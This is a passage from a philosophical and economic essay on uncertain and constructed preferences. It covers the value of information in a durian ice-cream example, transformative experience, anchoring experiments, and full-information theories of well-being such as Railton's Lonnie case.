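Now suppose that the shop offers a free taste that settles the matter. If she loves it, she buys the durian and gains 100 − 2 = 98. If she hates it, she buys vanilla and gains 1. Before tasting, her expected gain is:

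0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 1 = 49.5

The taste is therefore worth 41.5 to her. Almost all of that comes from avoiding the afternoon of misery.

A friend's report falls between the two. Suppose that half of all people love durian, and that the friend's reaction matches the customer's 80 per cent of the time. If the friend loved it, the customer's expected gain from durian rises to 0.8 × 98 − 0.2 × 82 = 62. If the friend hated it, the expected gain from durian falls to −46, so she should have vanilla, for a gain of 1. The friend is equally likely to have loved or hated it, so the customer's expected gain with the report is the average of 62 and 1, which is 31.5.

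| What she can find out before buying | Expected gain | Worth of finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Reaction of a stranger who matches her half the time | 8 | 0 |
| Reaction of a friend who matches her 60% of the time | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Reaction of a friend who matches her 80% of the time | 31.5 | 23.5 |
| Her own reaction to a free taste | 49.5 | 41.5 |

Below a match of about 54 per cent the report is worthless to her, because she would buy the durian whatever the friend said.

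The same calculation can be applied to forecasting errors. Suppose the customer has exaggerated both reactions, and their true values are 50 and −40. Durian is still the better choice, with an expected gain of 3. If the true values are 10 and −8, durian has an expected loss of 1 and she should have had the vanilla, because her reactions are weaker while the price and the value of vanilla are unchanged.

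Gilbert and colleagues found that people overestimated their reactions to bad events much more consistently than their reactions to good ones. If the customer exaggerates only her disgust, she will undervalue durian. Suppose she expects her disgust to rate −100, when it would really rate −40. She then puts the expected gain from durian at −2 instead of the true 28, and buys vanilla. People who make this mistake would turn down many new things that were worth trying, and an observer would conclude that they liked what they already had.

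### Can anyone put a number on an unknown experience?

The calculation starts from assumed values of 100 and −80. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people facing certain choices cannot work out such values, at least not in the way they usually think they should. Her examples include tasting durian, having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

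In a common picture of personal decisions, someone imagines what each outcome would be like for them, judges how good it would be, allows for how likely it is, and picks the best option. Paul argues that people cannot decide rationally this way when an outcome involves an experience they cannot imagine until they have had it. She calls such experiences epistemically transformative. She draws on the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has learned everything about the physics and biology of colour while living in a black-and-white room, but still learns something when she first sees red. Paul says that people who cannot know what an outcome would be like cannot assign it a value on that basis, however long they think about it.

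Having a first child may also change what a person cares about, which Paul calls personal transformation. Trying durian ice cream presumably doesn't have this effect, so it is a good test of whether unfamiliarity alone makes an experience hard to judge in advance.

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. This seems right about the durian ice cream. A customer who cannot imagine the flavour still has a reason to expect something good if a friend who shares her tastes raves about it. The speed-dating experiment also supports this view, since the women who had only a number knew almost nothing about what the date would be like and still made the better predictions. Dougherty and colleagues think that major life decisions can be hard for decision theory, but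 because of familiar problems that are not specific to new experiences.

Paul's position is harder to defend because she accepts that a person can know, without experiencing it, that being eaten by sharks would be terrible. Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera (2020), in *Transformative Experience and the Shark Problem*, ask how people could evaluate that outcome but not slightly less horrible ones. If someone can judge that a shark attack is worse than an ordinary afternoon, it would be strange for that ability to disappear at some point as the attack becomes milder.

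Richard Pettigrew's *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) shows how standard decision theory can handle this missing knowledge. The theory already lets people be uncertain about the state of the world, and Pettigrew includes in that state how much the person would value each outcome. Someone who has never tasted durian can then consider every value it might have for her, give each a probability and take the average weighted by those probabilities. She can do this without knowing what durian tastes like, as long as she knows how likely each value is. The ice-cream calculation is a simple case with only two possible values.

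Those probabilities will usually come from other people. Paul argues that someone who makes a major personal choice based on statistics about strangers has given up her own point of view, so the choice is no longer authentically hers. This objection has some force when a woman who has never wanted children decides to have one because a survey found that mothers were content, but very little when someone is choosing ice cream. Even the woman might treat the survey as one piece of evidence and her own reluctance as another, and we don't usually think that patients lose their point of view when they ask how often an operation succeeds. The greater problem with the survey is practical, because the mothers it describes may differ from her in the ways that matter.

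Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, also deny that a choice is irrational just because the person has never experienced the outcome. Standard decision theory requires a person's preferences to be coherent, but it doesn't require each preference to be based on imagining what the outcome would be like. Someone who has never tasted durian may prefer durian ice cream to vanilla because she is curious, or because her grandmother grew durian, and these preferences can be coherent. Coherence would make her choice rational, but it wouldn't make her more likely to enjoy the ice cream.

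Paul suggests that people instead base the choice on whether they want to discover what the new experience is like and who they would become by having it. This is sensible advice for the ice cream, and the sum can include it by adding a little to the value of durian for the pleasure of finding out.

So the replies seem to defeat the claim that nobody can rationally evaluate an outcome they cannot imagine. Paul has a stronger case about the limits of imagination itself, and the psychologists' results tend to support her. Picturing parenthood and trusting the feeling it gives is a poor way to evaluate it.

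### When to treat a taste like the weather

The calculation is the same whether the customer is unsure about her own taste or about the ice cream. If she knew she loved fresh durian but thought there was an even chance that the tub had gone off, she would get the same answer with the same values.

Russell and Norvig turn uncertainty about the reward function into uncertainty about a fact. They add a hidden fact to the description of the world, namely whether the customer likes durian. The reward function is then fixed, with durian worth 100 if the customer likes it and −80 if not. Because the customer is now uncertain only about the fact, the ordinary methods for reasoning about unknown facts apply.

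If she can learn nothing more before choosing, she can simplify further and treat durian as though it were certainly worth its average. This doesn't work if she can have a free taste first. Someone who had written down only 8 for durian and 1 for vanilla would see no reason to taste anything, because 8 is more than 1, and would miss the 41.5 that the taste is worth.

The conversion works only if tasting reveals an existing fact about what the person likes. It would need changing if eating durian created the liking for it. It also doesn't work for the man with circular pizza preferences, because he has no set of values to put into the sum.

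The values must also be on the same scale. The customer can compare her possible delight, her possible disgust and her mild liking for vanilla by how much she would pay to have or avoid each. It is less clear how someone would compare a life with children to a life without them if each would give her a different idea of what makes a life good.

She also needs some basis for estimating the odds. At these prices, an untasted durian is the better buy if the chance of loving it is above about 46 per cent. Her estimate of 50 per cent is so close to that threshold that a small error could reverse the decision. The estimate matters much less if she is offered a free taste, because she should accept the taste whatever the odds.

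Nobody has lived under a green sky, so people deciding whether they would like one cannot consult a survey or ask a neighbour or a relative with similar tastes. Looking through a tinted window would give them only a poor idea of it, because it would leave out other people's reactions and the knowledge that the change was permanent. They would have to rely on imagination, and would probably picture themselves looking up at the sky. In daily life their attention would mostly be on other things, so they would probably overestimate how much a green sky would affect their happiness.

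## Does experience reveal a preference or create one?

Suppose Russell finally tastes durian and loves it. He may have been disposed to love it all along and only discovered this with the first mouthful. Or eating it may have created the liking, helped by the company he was in and what he had heard about durian beforehand. The ice-cream calculation assumed that the liking was already there, and economists have mostly assumed the same about people in general. Since around 1970, psychologists have been collecting evidence against this assumption.

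### Preferences waiting to be found

The economist Charles Plott argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that everyone has coherent preferences, though their choices may not show it at first. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, someone facing an unfamiliar task makes the sort of mistakes that psychologists study. With enough practice, and enough reason to care about the result, she works out what she wants and her choices become stable. Psychology would then explain the early mistakes, and the theory of rational choice would explain the choices people settle on.

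Simonson's *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) makes a related claim about products people have not yet encountered. He accepts that people often construct preferences, but argues that much of the evidence for this comes from their difficulty in judging anything in isolation, which makes them rely on whatever comparison is available. He thinks they also have inherent preferences, lasting dispositions that exist before anything has tested them and can lie dormant until a suitable product appears. His examples include a pillow he liked immediately and the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive remote that hardly anyone can have wanted before hearing of it.

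Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply published with Simonson's paper, agreed that psychologists had overstated how far people construct their preferences. They suggested, however, that people usually have lasting dispositions towards broad qualities, such as comfort, speed or realism in games, rather than lasting preferences for particular products. A child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed to like sweet foods, and this disposition becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli once she has tasted both.

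Kivetz and colleagues also observed that some well-known evidence for construction depends on lasting preferences. For instance, a shop may sell more of one jam if it puts a clearly worse version beside it. This works only if customers can tell which version is worse, so they must already have some ranking of their own. But Kivetz and colleagues admitted that it is hard to test whether an inherent preference caused any particular choice. Simonson may have had a dormant preference for that pillow, or something in the shop that he never noticed may have made it attractive.

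Another reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), objected that the idea of an inherent preference was unclear. It also argued that people can construct a preference and then keep it, so a stable preference need not be inherent. The setting in which people choose something can affect both how much they expect to enjoy it and how much they actually do. If so, the fact that someone enjoys a pillow for years does not show that they had the preference before they bought it.

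### Preferences made in the asking

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic thinks that people often put their preferences together on the spot because they have no master list of values to consult. This is especially so when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes, surgery and the environment. He quotes a joke about three baseball umpires, in which one calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic likens these preferences to the third umpire's pitches.

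His evidence includes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair of bets, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average:

11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9

2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9

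Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when the researchers asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88 per cent priced the long shot higher, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safe bet. This last group reversed their ranking of the bets between choosing and pricing, although economic theory treats the two questions as equivalent.

Later experiments suggested why these reversals happen. People naming a price seem to start from the amount they could win, 79 chips, and not lower it enough, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant meals, which are harder to match with a price.

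Plott had tried to eliminate these reversals in 1979, when he and David Grether listed thirteen possible objections to the psychologists' work, including that psychologists had run the experiments, and designed new experiments to address them. The reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. This seems to support the discovered preference hypothesis, though people may have learned to be consistent to avoid the penalties, without discovering preferences they already had.

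As well as gambles, Slovic describes a study about air quality. People usually chose cleaner air over a better computer, yet tended to put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41 per cent reversed their ranking in this way. Neither the choice nor the price is obviously the true preference. Slovic endorses a suggestion that people who survey the public about environmental values should think of themselves as architects, who help to build a defensible value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one that already exists.

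### Prices from a Social Security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested how much an irrelevant number can influence what people are willing to pay. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Their answers could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer carefully.

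Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $55.64 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. Students with high numbers also offered more for every other product. Yet the vast majority valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the overall level of the prices depends on an accident but the differences between them make sense.

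They explain it with a student whose number ends in 25 and who has only a rough idea of what wine is worth to her, perhaps $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she could reasonably say yes or no. If she says yes, she then has to say that the rare bottle is worth more than $25, because she knows it is better. Anyone who remembers their earlier choices and tries to stay consistent with them will produce an orderly set of preferences, whatever they based the first choice on.

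This is a problem for an observer because this student's choices would pass any test of consistency. A reward function inferred from them would fit her behaviour well, but it would partly reflect her Social Security number.

People often have to guess what a bottle of wine will be like, so ignorance of the product could explain some of these results. Ariely and colleagues therefore switched to an unpleasant noise, which people could hear in full before they put a price on it. In one experiment, 132 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest.

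The students then stated the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. After each answer, a computer drew a price at random. If it was higher than the student's price, she heard the noise and received the computer's price, but if it was lower, she heard no noise and received no money. Under this rule, a student does best to state her true minimum, because asking for more only risks missing a price she would have accepted.

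Students who had started with the 50-cent question asked for an average of 59.6 cents, against 39.8 cents for those who had started with the 10-cent question. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises. They went through the three lengths three times. Prices fell after the first round, but the gap between the groups did not close. Under Plott's hypothesis, it should have closed, at least with enough repetition. In another version, students bid against others in their group for the chance to be paid to listen. Bids within each group grew more alike, but groups that had started with a low price did not move closer to those that had started with a high one.

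*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after they had sampled it. The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who gets his friends to pay him to let them whitewash a fence. If people can be unsure whether to pay for an experience or ask to be paid for it, then even whether they want it can be arbitrary.

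Researchers dispute how strong these effects are. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried to repeat the work with ordinary goods and with lotteries, and found very weak effects for the goods and none for the lotteries (Collins, *Replicating anchoring effects*). Maniadis, Tufano and List reran the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and concluded that people should be cautious about striking first results in general. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, that the rerun's results were entirely consistent with the original and that Maniadis and colleagues were wrong to call it a failure to replicate.

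So an irrelevant number may not usually triple what someone will pay. A smaller effect would mean that people start with a narrower range of acceptable prices, but it would not affect the argument about the student and the wine, which requires only that the first answer be somewhat arbitrary.

### A disposition to react

Many philosophers would say that both sides are partly right. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, while many economists use the word only to describe behaviour. Other writers tie preferences more closely to dispositions to choose. A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar, for example, is soluble even in a dry jar, because it would dissolve in water.

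On this view, Russell's unknown preference about durian is the way he would react if he ate some. That disposition exists now, even if he never tries the fruit, but the liking begins only when he eats it. So Plott and Simonson would be right that there was something to discover, and Slovic would be right that the preference, in the sense of an actual ranking of durian above vanilla, was not stored beforehand.

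People can react differently to the same thing depending on how they come to it. Suppose a woman would love a green sky if the colour changed over thirty years, too slowly for her to notice from one month to the next. If it changed overnight, she would hate it, and would still hate it thirty years later. She has both dispositions today. If her preference is defined by how she would react to a green sky, then it is equally true that she prefers a green sky to a blue one and that she prefers a blue sky to a green one.

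Counting the route as part of the outcome, as Russell's complete futures do, removes the contradiction. The woman could then have a settled ranking, with the gradual green sky at the top, today's blue in the middle and the sudden green at the bottom. But she could not learn how she ranks "a green sky" from any experience of one, because she can only experience a green sky that arrived in some particular way.

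Another possibility is that only one of the two routes shows her real preference, but it is hard to say which. People who distrust the lamps in a shop can check a coat's colour in daylight, but neither way of meeting a green sky clearly corresponds to daylight. The overnight change might provoke a panic that has little to do with the colour, and she might accept the gradual one only because it never gives her occasion to object. Ariely and colleagues quote the economist John Rae, who noticed in 1834 that a heavy new tax on a wine could stop people drinking it altogether, whereas a tax that began small and grew slowly might not put them off. It would be odd to conclude that the slow tax had revealed how much they were really willing to pay.

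Testing for a disposition can also create it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a device that makes the wire live whenever anything touches it. Anyone who tests the wire will find a current, although there was none before the test. If the first taste of durian created a liking for it in the same way, everyone who tried it would report liking it, but they would be wrong to say they had liked it all along.

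### Does the order matter?

These examples suggest a test in which people have the same experiences in different orders and with different descriptions. If they end up with the same ranking every time, the experience revealed a preference they already had. If the ranking depends on the order or the description, the experience at least partly created the preference.

Ariely and colleagues effectively ran this test on 90 students, using longer versions of the noise and a first price taken from each student's Social Security number. They had some students price the shortest noise first and work up, while others started with the longest and worked down.

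| Length of noise | Average price demanded, shortest first | Average price demanded, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The prices fail the test, because students who had worked up from the shortest noise asked for more money to hear five minutes of it than students who had started with the longest asked for to hear ten. The ranking of the three lengths passes, since both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but this was predictable because people would rather hear less of a horrible sound.

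At the end, the students ranked five minutes of the noise against ten other annoyances. On average it came second, just behind missing a bus by a few seconds and just ahead of buying a carton of spoiled milk. Neither the order of the noises nor the Social Security number had a detectable effect on where students placed it. They seem to have known roughly how bad the noise was compared with other annoyances, while having little idea what that was worth in dollars.

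Another of the experiments, which involved no money, suggests that rankings can be made up as well as prices, because people's rankings depended on the first question they were asked. In Berkeley, 59 people sampled the noise and a drink made of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar. The researchers first asked half of them whether they would prefer a medium-sized drink or one minute of the noise, and asked the other half about three minutes. Everyone then said, for a range of lengths, whether they would rather hear the noise or have the drink. On average, those first asked about one minute would tolerate 82 seconds of noise before they preferred the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would tolerate 162 seconds. So if the noise lasted two minutes, an average member of the first group would choose the drink and an average member of the second would choose the noise.

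A formula that Kivetz and colleagues take from Amos Tversky and Simonson helps to reconcile these results. It divides the value of an option *x*, when a person meets it in a setting *S*, into two parts:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here v(x) is what the option is worth to the person in any setting, g(x, S) is what the setting adds or takes away, and θ is the weight given to the setting. In the original, the setting is the set of other options on offer, but it could also include what the person went through beforehand. If θ is zero, the preference is entirely inherent and order makes no difference.

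When θ is above zero, the result depends on how far apart the options are in value. Suppose one option is worth 10 more than another in itself, and no setting can shift the difference by more than 4. The first option will rank higher in every setting. If it is worth only 2 more, some settings will reverse the ranking. For most people, a keyboard is worth much more than a trackball, but two minutes of noise and a vinegary drink are about equally unpleasant. Experience can therefore reveal a person's ranking of some options and partly create their ranking of others, so the test has to be applied to each pair separately.

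It also needs care when applied to individuals. A person can taste durian for the first time only once, so researchers can't test both orders on her. They have to assign different people to different orders at random and compare the groups, which can hide opposite effects on different people. If starting with durian turned half of the people against it and the other half in favour of it, the group averages might not change.

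The test can show that experience created a preference, but passing it cannot fully rule this out, because a preference that every sequence of experiences creates looks just like one that every sequence reveals. Almost anyone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day for a year will end up wanting a cigarette, whatever order they try the brands in. It would be strange to say that they had always wanted to smoke, though they were susceptible to the craving.

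Failing this test can also mislead, because some effects of order wear off. Orange juice tastes sour straight after cake, but that says little about how the drinker ranks it. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) concluded that constructed preferences are transient, so it makes sense to ask people again after some days. A difference that has disappeared by then was probably measurement noise, while one that remains is better evidence that the two routes left people with different preferences.

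Both theories can explain why preferences become stable, so stability does not distinguish between them, though people sometimes use it as the test. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle ground that most researchers accept, in which people construct preferences when they are new to something and experience then makes those preferences more stable. Plott also expects choices to settle with experience, but the theories differ on where they settle. If people discover their preferences, someone who starts from a misleading first impression should end up making the same choices as if she had started from a fair one. If people construct them, she may settle on different choices and keep making them.

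In another of the noise experiments, Ariely and colleagues asked 44 students about three different noises, with a suggested price for each. Half of the students saw the prices 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the rest saw them in reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three prices. Those who had begun with 90 cents still wanted 63.1 cents on average, compared with 45.3 cents for those who had begun with 10, even though the last price they had seen was 10 cents. The first price influenced their answers about a different noise more than the latest price did. However, the experiment took about 25 minutes, and Plott could reasonably answer that this is very little experience, though that answer would be less convincing if the effect persisted after a year.

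The markets that eliminated preference reversals do not show that people discovered preferences they already had, though they are often taken as evidence of this. Someone who loses money each time her prices contradict her choices will learn to bring them into line, either by lowering her price for the long shot or by choosing it more often. To show that she had discovered a preference, the experiment would need to start similar people from different prices and find that they converged on the same ranking of the bets.

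### Trials that change the taste

Even a fair trial gives people more experience of what they are judging, and this can change how much they like it. In experiments that the psychologist Robert Zajonc published in 1968, people saw invented words and Chinese-style characters up to 25 times each. They later guessed that those they had seen most often had better meanings. Faces they had seen more often also seemed more likeable. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect because people had learned only what the words or faces looked like.

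A researcher who compares two unfamiliar fruits can allow for the effect of familiarity by serving each the same number of times. It is much harder to compare something new with something people have known all their lives. Someone who has lived under a blue sky for forty years has had far more exposure to it than any trial could give her to a green one. If she still prefers blue after the trial, those forty years may be part of the reason, but a preference for green could also come partly from the familiarity she gained during the trial.

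Adaptation is a separate process, in which a reaction weakens while its cause continues. People stop noticing a smell after a while in the same room. Someone would probably judge durian more harshly on entering the room than half an hour later. Ariely and colleagues chose their noise partly because earlier work had found that people hardly get used to it or grow more sensitive to it.

Adaptation changes how much people like something more directly than it changes what they prefer. People who move next to a busy road may stop minding the traffic and still choose a quiet street when they next move house. An observer who saw only that their complaints had stopped might conclude that they had come to prefer the noise, and would have to offer them a quiet street to find out whether they had.

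Strohmaier and Messerli's distinction between derived and fundamental preferences helps sort out such cases. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will want the left one once she learns it is the winner. Her preference for the left ticket is new, but it derives from a preference for winning that she already had. A fundamental preference does not rest on any other, and if it changes, new information cannot be the whole explanation. Strohmaier and Messerli also allow that people can start with no preference between two options and acquire one, as when someone gradually ranks the films on a streaming service.

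A first taste of durian could do any of these things. A man might learn from it that durian tastes like custard, which he has always loved, in which case his new preference is derived from the old one. But if he hates the first piece and loves the tenth, although he knew the flavour by the second, more than his information has changed. The free sample in the ice-cream shop would then have shown his first reaction accurately but predicted his later one poorly. If he is buying a single ice cream, only the first reaction matters. If he is deciding whether to move to a town where durian is in every kitchen, eating it for a month would be a better test, though the month may change his answer.

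## Would a fully informed version of the person settle the question?

A man who eats durian for a month learns about the fruit, but his tastes may also change. To get the information without the change in tastes, philosophers imagine a version of him who already knows everything relevant and ask what that version would want. On this proposal, what someone really prefers, or what is good for them, is what they would want with full information and experience, even if they never get either.

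Simple cases make the idea attractive. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it, but has no desire to try it. Eating it could still benefit him. A woman may desperately want to marry her school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and the marriage would then do her no good.

### From Mill's judges to Harsanyi's true preferences

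Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if people who know two things well prefer one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that one does more for their well-being. Mill's judges were real people, and he relied on cases where almost all of them agreed. The test doesn't help with durian, because people who know it well disagree. Henry Sidgwick's version needs only one person, because he identified the desirable with what someone would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it.

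In 1979 Richard Brandt turned this into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes how the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every fact that might affect a particular desire. The facts come from the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and nobody tells her what she ought to want. Brandt proposed that "good" should mean whatever it is rational to desire, meaning whatever she would desire after this process.

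Limiting the information to what scientists know at the time keeps the procedure realistic, but it makes a person's good depend on when they live. A smoker in 1920 could have dwelt on everything scientists knew about tobacco and still wanted a cigarette, so by Brandt's definition smoking would have been good for him. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, thought this kind of relativity implausible.

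The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant information, always reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally (quoted in Egonsson 2006). He thought that only these preferences should count when we decide what to do for people.

Harsanyi writes about what people prefer and Brandt about what is good for them, and these can differ. With full information, a woman might still want the sky to stay blue for people not yet born, although it would make no difference to her own life. Sobel notes that theorists of well-being usually exclude some informed desires so that self-sacrifice remains possible, but have found it hard to say which. A machine meant to satisfy preferences would not have to make that distinction, because it would count the woman's wish whether or not fulfilling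 it was good for her.

### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the best-known version, using the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which people often cannot detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness, but he finds the thought of them distasteful.

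Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Lonnie-Plus has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. He can foresee how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids and what would happen if Lonnie went without them. Railton's definition, for any person A and informed counterpart A+, is roughly:

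*X is good for A if and only if A+ would want himself to want X, or to seek it, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances.*

The definition would be simpler if it used only what A+ wants for himself, but it would then give wrong answers. Lonnie-Plus wants no more information because he already has it all, but he could still want Lonnie to be curious about why he feels ill. Similarly, a fully informed Russell would know exactly how he reacts to durian, so he would have no reason to taste it to find out, but he might well want the real Russell to try some.

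Lonnie-Plus is a way of identifying what is good for Lonnie, but facts about Lonnie himself make it good for him. These include his lack of water, his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. Railton calls these facts the reduction basis and says that they give Lonnie an objective interest in drinking clear fluids. They explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend clear fluids, and they would hold even if nobody ever imagined Lonnie-Plus.

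Lonnie could also discover them by luck. In Railton's story he drinks the milk and feels worse, then notices a sign for 7-Up and buys a few bottles because he knows the brand. By the next morning he feels much better. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton thinks people learn much of what is good for them through this kind of trial and error. This learning depends on having the right experiences, and he accepts that many people live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

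Lonnie is an easy case because he wants to feel better and is only mistaken about how. Telling him about the dehydration would correct his choice of means. Russell's question about durian is harder, since he may want to know whether the taste is worth having for its own sake. We could say that he wants an enjoyable dessert and doesn't know which one he would enjoy. That description works for ice cream, but it is much less natural for a choice between having children and not having them, or between a blue sky and a green one, where the person may have no further goal that both options serve.

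### Why correct what people want?

David Enoch, another philosopher, thinks there is no good reason to take this approach. People check the batteries in a watch because the watch can show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no reason to check. Similarly, Enoch argues, if people's desires determine what is good for them, there is no reason to correct those desires first.

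Sobel replies that the correction concerns what the options are like, and those facts don't depend on what anybody wants. He compares it to a careful tasting of ice creams, in which the organisers vary the order of the flavours and have people clear their palates. They do this so that each taster reacts to the ice cream itself and not to a lingering taste of toothpaste, and they don't need an opinion about which flavour people ought to like. In the same way, a desire based on a false picture of an option is a desire for something that isn't on offer. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart, for example, wants a happy marriage to him, which isn't available.

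This seems a good answer to Enoch. It also sets a high standard, because the informed person must know accurately what it would be like to live through each option, and the other objections cast doubt on whether anyone could know this.

### Knowing two lives at once

Fifteen years earlier, Sobel (1994) had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach was unworkable. Gwern reconstructs his argument step by step in *Against utilitarianism*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong. The argument applies to the school leaver choosing between mining and librarianship.

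Suppose her adviser knows both lives only from descriptions. Some of what matters about a life may be impossible to learn without living it, as Paul also argued, so this adviser isn't fully informed.

Suppose instead that the adviser lives one life after the other and remembers both. After forty years underground, a quiet library might seem like paradise to her, but the school leaver, going there straight from school, might find it dull. The adviser would therefore know what the library is like for a retired miner, not what it would be like for the school leaver. Sobel's own example is a first kiss. Nobody could compare all the first kisses they might have had by going through them in turn, because only one of them would be a first.

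The adviser could avoid this by forgetting the mine before she starts at the library and getting all her memories back at the end. But as a miner she may have come to value the company of her shift above everything, and as a librarian she may have come to value the quiet, so each life would look better to her while she was living it. When her memories return, she needs some way to combine the judgements of the two people she became, and the idea of full information doesn't provide one.

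Rosati (1995) raises a related worry about such "Ideal Advisors". According to a review by Norlin (1995), she contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of determined obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires a particular kind of character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that she might have no personality of her own left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but does not prove that she is impossible.

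Several replies lower the standard. Gwern rejects the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake, since hardly any method of judging could meet it. A reader of the essay points out that people can tell a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, without living through both. Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis Gwern discusses, argues that an adviser could assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Another reader suggests that if well-informed versions of a person would disagree about which of two lives to choose, we should say the lives cannot be ranked.

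With these replies, the theory can handle the case of the baboons, and probably Lonnie's, but only by giving up the hope that full information would let a person rank every pair of futures. Railton hoped that a large change in someone's beliefs could be broken into small ones, each with a fairly predictable effect on what they want. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, and called that "a big 'if'". People's rankings of noises and drinks depend on which question comes first, so it is hard to be confident that the order in which someone learned everything would make no difference.

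The colour of the sky raises a mild form of this difficulty. Two lives could differ only in that colour, so the adviser would not need a different character to appreciate each. But someone who remembers a blue sky will see a green one as a change, while someone born under a green sky will see it as ordinary. To know what both lives are like, the adviser would have to grow up under one sky, forget it, and then grow up under the other. If she preferred whichever colour she had grown up with, there would be no single preferred colour for full information to reveal.

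### Would the real person have to listen?

Even if the adviser gives a clear answer, the person may not care about it. Rosati also raises this objection, and Murphy (1999) compares it to the complaint about John Rawls's theory of justice that an agreement between imaginary people need not bind real ones.

Norlin illustrates Rosati's point with the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. To understand how much this hurts them, a fully informed version of her would need empathy that the real woman lacks. With that empathy, the informed version wants to stop. The real woman may be unmoved by this, just as someone who hates chocolate would be unmoved to hear that a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order chocolate pie.

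Railton's wording deals with the pie case. The adviser has to say what she would want in the actual woman's position, with the actual woman's tastes, and she would have no reason to want chocolate for someone who would hate it. Sobel adds that a thing can suit people before they want it. If a woman would like butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, that is a fact about her, so "try it, you might like it" gives her a reason that she need not find alien.

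The wording helps less with empathy, because the adviser might want the woman to become kinder, and that is more than trying a new flavour. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) defends the theory by treating people's ideals as part of what motivates them. If the woman sometimes wishes she were gentler, the advice connects with something she already cares about. If she has never wished it, Rosati's objection seems right to me. Her friends' feelings may still give her a moral reason to stop, but it is hard to see why her imaginary self's wishes should add to it.

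Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing. The real woman could then, in principle, reach the adviser's view herself. Lonnie could understand dehydration and Russell could taste durian, so both still get an answer. But someone incapable of empathy would get no advice that depended on empathy.

### The same facts in different forms

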